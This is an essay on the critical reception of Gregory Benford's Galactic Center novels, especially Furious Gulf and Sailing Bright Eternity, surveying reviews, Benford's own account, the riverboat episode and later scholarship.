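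The charge of contrivance is only partly fair. Benford prepared for the codes a book earlier, in the mechs' debate about the *Argo*, and this book's prologue shows machines that have evolved to feel fear and pain. The LibraryThing reviewer's larger point is harder to answer. Publishers Weekly says tenacity sets humans apart in Benford's universe, and Benford said much the same in an interview that West quotes, calling our species "damned hard to kill". Tenacity does get the three Bishops to the center alive. But many tenacious people die on the way, and the mechs are finally beaten by something the survivors inherited and didn't know they had.

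Steve King, also on Goodreads, objects to the Highers and Old Ones. He had liked the idea that humans were bit players in a galaxy full of more advanced beings, and he feels the last book makes a mockery of it by revealing that these beings engineered everything. He also complains that a magic bird from a higher power carries a character wherever the plot needs him.

The Highers are not all-powerful, however. The one that comes for Carlos is too late to save him and asks Walmsley to forgive the error, because "We are finite, all." David defends the older powers by arguing that people like to think the universe revolves around them, a conceit Benford doesn't share. That is a good reason to include such beings, but it doesn't quite answer King's complaint. The galaxy's oldest minds spend their time arranging the fortunes of one human family, so the galaxy does revolve around people to some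 extent.

A long epilogue follows the main characters after the war. David found it rather sad. He writes that there is no "happily ever after", "but there is an after", and compares its outlook to Shakespeare's lines about all the world being a stage and men and women merely players. The novel closes with a timeline that fits the events of all six books into four pages, as Christian Sauvé notes in *The Galactic Center Series, Gregory Benford* (2000).

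## What critics have said of the series, 1994 to 2026

Almost all reviewers of the last two novels agree that Benford is very good at physics. They disagree about his characters and about whether the plot advances.

The first reviewers judged Benford as a writer of "hard" science fiction, which he defined for the Los Angeles Times in 1994 as fiction that is "scientifically scrupulous". The newspaper also quoted a Washington Post reviewer who called him "just about the best novelist now at work" in hard science fiction, but said the field was shrinking rapidly.

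### The first reviews, 1994 and 1995

Kirkus Reviews thought *Furious Gulf* was strongest on the crowded stars and hot gas around the black hole, but found its future human culture "pallid". About 28,000 years from now, the Bishops still talk about clambakes, drink apricot brandy and sample a folk treat called Koca-Koola. The reviewer found much depth only in Toby, who grows from a pouting adolescent into a capable heir.

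The clambakes are hard to defend because the mechs dried out Snowglade, so Toby would have seen few clams, if any. But a people who carry their ancestors on chips might keep old words for things they have never seen, and Koca-Koola is the same kind of joke as "Family Brit". Benford described the underlying problem in a 1997 autobiographical essay, which appears in the reference entry *Benford, Gregory 1941- (Gregory Albert Benford, Sterling Blake)*. His far-future humans had to be enormously different from us, but they also had to "seem strange, yet understandable". Familiar details like apricot brandy help make them understandable, but don't make them different from us.

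Publishers Weekly had fewer doubts. It described *Furious Gulf* as a chase followed by a discovery, called it "tautly plotted" and said the series had overtaken Isaac Asimov's Foundation novels in ambition. (Asimov's books follow the fall of a galactic empire and the effort to build another. Benford added a novel of his own to them in 1997.)

A year later, Kirkus Reviews called *Sailing Bright Eternity* an "amorphous drama" but said its well-realized characters carried it as much as Benford's inventiveness did. This is a large change from "pallid", and Walmsley is probably part of the reason. He narrates much of the book, and by now he has a family and much to regret. David, the Goodreads reviewer who admired the last fight with the Mantis, added a quarter of a star because Walmsley had improved from a jerk to a curmudgeon.

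Publishers Weekly gave the finale its highest praise and its plainest warning. It called the six books "the most important and involving hard SF series yet written", but said that several chapters might confound even readers who had followed Walmsley since 1977. It also said that the novel took its kind of science fiction to "either its apotheosis or its death knell", because the physics had become so strange that stories based on it often read more like fantasy. In Booklist, Carl Hays found the prose somewhat pedantic but the finish dazzling, according to the same reference entry. These are short trade reviews, meant mainly for booksellers and librarians, and they give few reasons for their verdicts.

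### Benford's own account, 1997

Benford gave more reasons, some of which support his critics. In his essay, he says he had planned to write three more novels quickly and finish by 1989. After *Tides of Light* he turned to another book, then stalled. In 1990 he had to rethink the whole logic of the series, and he realized "with a sinking feeling" that one more novel wouldn't be enough. He had intended *Furious Gulf* to be the last. He thinks the series lost its momentum and some of its readers because of the delay.

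By the end, Benford had worked out that the climaxes of a series should rise like a stairway, each with higher stakes than the last. He had also refused to rely on miracles, including offstage events "which just happen to put people where you need them". If Steve King's complaint about the magic bird is accurate, Benford broke that rule in the final book.

Benford had always wanted the series to recall *Star Maker* (1937), in which the British writer Olaf Stapledon surveys the history of the cosmos with hardly any individual characters. But he wanted to fit that scale into a modern novel with rounded characters. He therefore had them talk with aliens, machines and magnetic minds, so that a narrator wouldn't have to explain everything. He says this decision made more work for him than anything else in the series. It is also part of the reason so much of the last two books consists of ancient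 beings explaining things to Toby and Walmsley.

A writer who covers tens of thousands of years still needs a human point of view to keep readers interested. The critic Gary Wolfe calls this the "Stapledon problem". According to Tomislav on Goodreads, Wolfe discusses the series in a lecture on evolution and deep time in his video course *How Great Science Fiction Works*. Benford's solutions are the slow Lanes, which keep Walmsley alive, and the Bishops, who pass the story from father to son. Tomislav reread all six books because of the lecture. He found parts of the last one tedious, but thought nobody could judge it apart from the rest of the series.

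Benford's essay also includes the closing words he wrote for *A Galactic Odyssey*, a Japanese television series on astronomy that first aired in 1990 and 1991. In them he says he believes life will outlast the decay of matter, as the mechs try to do in *Sailing Bright Eternity*. He also hopes there will always be a role for "beings capable of knowing joy", which presumably include the mechs, since pleasure can kill them.

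### The Mantis again, 1999

Benford returned to the Mantis in "A Hunger for the Infinite", a novella he wrote for Robert Silverberg's 1999 anthology *Far Horizons*. According to the blurb on Margins, a book-listing site, pilots have reached True Center to destroy anything that matters to the mechs, while a character called Paris has a different aim. The blurb also dates the start of humanity's decline to 3600 AD. Humans from Earth couldn't have reached True Center before about the year 28,000, so the date can't refer to humans there unless it uses a different calendar from ours.

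The Mantis's curiosity about people sets it apart from earlier machines in the genre. Brown's essay in the magazine Reactor places Benford's mechs in the tradition of Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, alien machines that hate organic life and date from stories of the 1960s. A Berserker would have no reason to keep Fanny's mind. King thought the Mantis a splendid villain, and he wrote on Goodreads in 2018 that he hoped Benford would someday write more about mech society. The novella, published nineteen years earlier, had already tried to show how a mech thinks.

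Benford had discussed such minds for years with his friend Marvin Minsky, a leading theorist of artificial intelligence. According to Benford, Minsky saw worry about death and individuality as a feature of biological creatures. Intelligences that never went through natural selection wouldn't need it, and if they could copy themselves indefinitely, they wouldn't care much about any one copy. This is close to what the Higher tells Walmsley over Carlos's body. But Benford also thought that any machines able to reproduce would inevitably come under natural selection. His photovores have done so and fear death, so Minsky's view fits the great minds farther out better than the machines they herd.

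### Is the series padded?

In March 2000 Paul Witcover introduced an interview with Benford in Sci Fi Weekly by calling the series "one of the most ambitious and enthralling sagas in all of science fiction". Introductions to interviews tend to be complimentary, and Witcover gives little argument for his praise.

A month later, Christian Sauvé reviewed the six books one at a time and decided they weren't worth the money. In the first, he objected to "ecological hysteria", a three-way marriage and a sasquatch that never returns. He called *Great Sky River* a "major, major let down" with a setup familiar from *Mad Max*, and thought only attentive readers would see how it connected to the first two books. He liked Killeen's fall through the planet in *Tides of Light* but complained that the novel ends as it began, aboard a ship heading somewhere. He wrote that *Furious Gulf* finally gets moving,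 though some would say backward.

He mainly objects that Benford writes "in loops" that return the reader to the same point 20, 50 or 300 pages later. He counts more than a hundred pages of wandering in *Furious Gulf* and some three hundred in *Sailing Bright Eternity*, about half the combined length of the paperbacks he lists, which run to 341 and 445 pages. He suggests that anyone who wants only the essentials should read the four-page timeline at the end. Benford wrote in a 2008 update to his essay that he was "genuinely surprised" to find he could construct such a timeline.

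Sauvé is too hard on *Tides of Light*. The ship is the same at the end, but Shibo is dead, a cyborg has joined the crew, and Toby is carrying the recording that nearly takes him over in the next book. Sauvé thinks the beginning and end of the series are better than the middle, but several reviewers on Goodreads prefer the middle. Mike Franklin thought the last two books deteriorated into confusion. Timothy James recommends reading only *Tides of Light*. Cramer enjoyed spotting parallels with the *Odyssey* in *Great Sky River* and said in 1987 that the novel set new standards for hard science fiction.

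Keith Ferrell makes the fullest defense of the finale in *Benford, Gregory Albert*, an undated essay that lists nothing later than 2000. He concedes that the last novel might seem inscrutable to anyone who hasn't read the others. For those who have, he finds a surprisingly emotional transcendence in long passages of "essentially poetic" prose that plays with typography. He writes that Benford achieved "a true ending" that conveys how fragile intelligence is and how it persists in an indifferent universe. Ferrell and Sauvé may well be describing the same pages, since a long meditation on fragile minds will feel like padding to a reader who wants each chapter to advance the war.

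### The riverboat

Readers most often want to cut Toby's journey down the river of space-time. Roger Burk found it bewildering and was reminded of Philip José Farmer's *The Fabulous Riverboat*, in which Mark Twain is a character. David O'Brien wanted about half the novel summarized, including almost all of Toby's "Sawyer-eske" adventures. Tomislav called the sequence superfluous.

Benford first published one section of *Sailing Bright Eternity* as a short story, "Down the River Road," in *After the King*, a January 1992 anthology in honor of J. R. R. Tolkien. He later revised it for the novel. The reviewer Tim was disappointed by the book as a whole and found only this section engaging. He still preferred it as a short story, because he thought the revision only "sort of" fits.

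Benford's essay doesn't mention "Down the River Road", but it suggests how it may have originated. When he was stuck on a novel, he pretended to be working on something else and wrote that. The new piece usually turned out to belong to the novel after some adjustment, though he sometimes didn't know for years. Meanwhile he tried to publish it separately. The story came out while he was struggling to finish the series, so it was quite possibly one of these pieces.

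The episode's origin supports the complaint. Benford could publish it by itself in a Tolkien anthology, so it doesn't depend on the war with the mechs, and it seems to add little to that plot. Toby does find Killeen, so the journey isn't quite one of Sauvé's loops, but the search could have taken far fewer pages. David, who liked the novel better than most of these readers, thought the episode had some good moments but felt like a distraction, and noted that it ends abruptly.

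Still, there is a case for the river. Twain's Huckleberry Finn goes down the Mississippi to escape his father, whereas Toby, who ran from his father in *Furious Gulf*, now travels down a river to find him, much as Killeen once searched for Abraham. Benford also knew the setting from growing up near Mobile, in what he calls a "Huck Finn world" of muddy rivers and pine forests. According to his SF Encyclopedia entry, he had already reworked William Faulkner's "The Bear" as a hunt for an alien machine on a moon of Jupiter.

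The river also gives the Esty a shape that readers can picture. King never got any feeling for the place and suspected it had no rules, but everyone knows how a river with towns along its banks works. These are good reasons to include a river, but they don't justify spending so long on it while the mechs are hunting Toby and the Mantis is still alive.

### Later judgments, 2014 to 2026

George Slusser's *Gregory Benford* (University of Illinois Press, 2014) was the first comprehensive study of Benford's work. In *All Hail the Slide Rule?*, Jerome Winter (2014) called it superb, though he miscounted the series as eight novels instead of six. According to Winter, Slusser thinks Benford does away with the divisions between mind and body and between machine and organism, leaving a "striving monad", a phrase that draws on Spinoza, Emerson and Leibniz. In Leibniz's philosophy, monads are the simple,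 mindlike units that make up everything. Spinoza held that each thing strives to go on existing.

This suits the end of the series well, since mechs that become plasma and Bishops who keep running are both trying to go on existing, but it is harder to square with Benford's own description. He says the theme that slowly emerged as he wrote was that intelligence depends on what it is made of, so evolved humans and adaptive machines think in "wildly different styles". On that view, the division between machine and organism matters a great deal and explains why the two sides can't agree about what happened to Carlos.

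Winter objects that Slusser dismisses questions of race, gender and identity as having little to do with science. In an interview in the same book, Benford is similarly skeptical of reading science fiction as a "mask over social comment". Winter doesn't apply the objection to the last two Galactic Center novels, but it has some merit there, because they are about refugees whom a stronger power calls vermin and tries to exterminate. A critic can read the mechs literally and still ask how the novels treat that persecution.

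Benford's *Galactic Center Companion* also appeared in 2014. It reprints "A Hunger for the Infinite" and his 1988 Astrophysical Journal paper on the galactic center, along with essays on how he wrote the series, two critics' surveys and an interview. West warned that the mathematics was intense and called the book essential for diehard fans. The interview is probably Witcover's "Mean, stupid, ugly, and the terror of all other species", which takes its title from the answer in which Benford calls humans hard to kill.

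In 2015 the website Edge asked writers and scientists what they thought about machines that think. In *Fear Not The AI*, Benford (2015) called Frankenstein a misleading icon and trusted the "nay-sayers" to keep artificial intelligence from turning out that way. He put the chance that a self-driving car's algorithm would suddenly and deliberately kill its passenger at zero, "if you're smart in designing it". This view is compatible with the novels, because mechs, unlike cars, reproduce and have no living designers.

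The SF Encyclopedia, which last updated its entry in October 2025, treats the series as Benford's major large-scale project but credits his breakthrough to *Timescape*, his 1980 novel about physicists. It finds the Aspects an interesting early use of avatars. It also says that his grasp of character sometimes faltered, as Kirkus Reviews had complained in 1994. It adds that he offers "formidable intellectual games" to readers willing to think harder than normal.

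Ordinary readers have rated the finale fairly well. Of its 1,223 ratings on Goodreads, 812, or about two-thirds, are four or five stars, and only 89 are one or two. But these raters are self-selected, since few people reach the sixth book of a series they dislike. Some readers do say they kept going only to learn how the story ended. In February 2026 Martin Gaede called the novel a fitting conclusion and praised it for not offering a tidy resolution.
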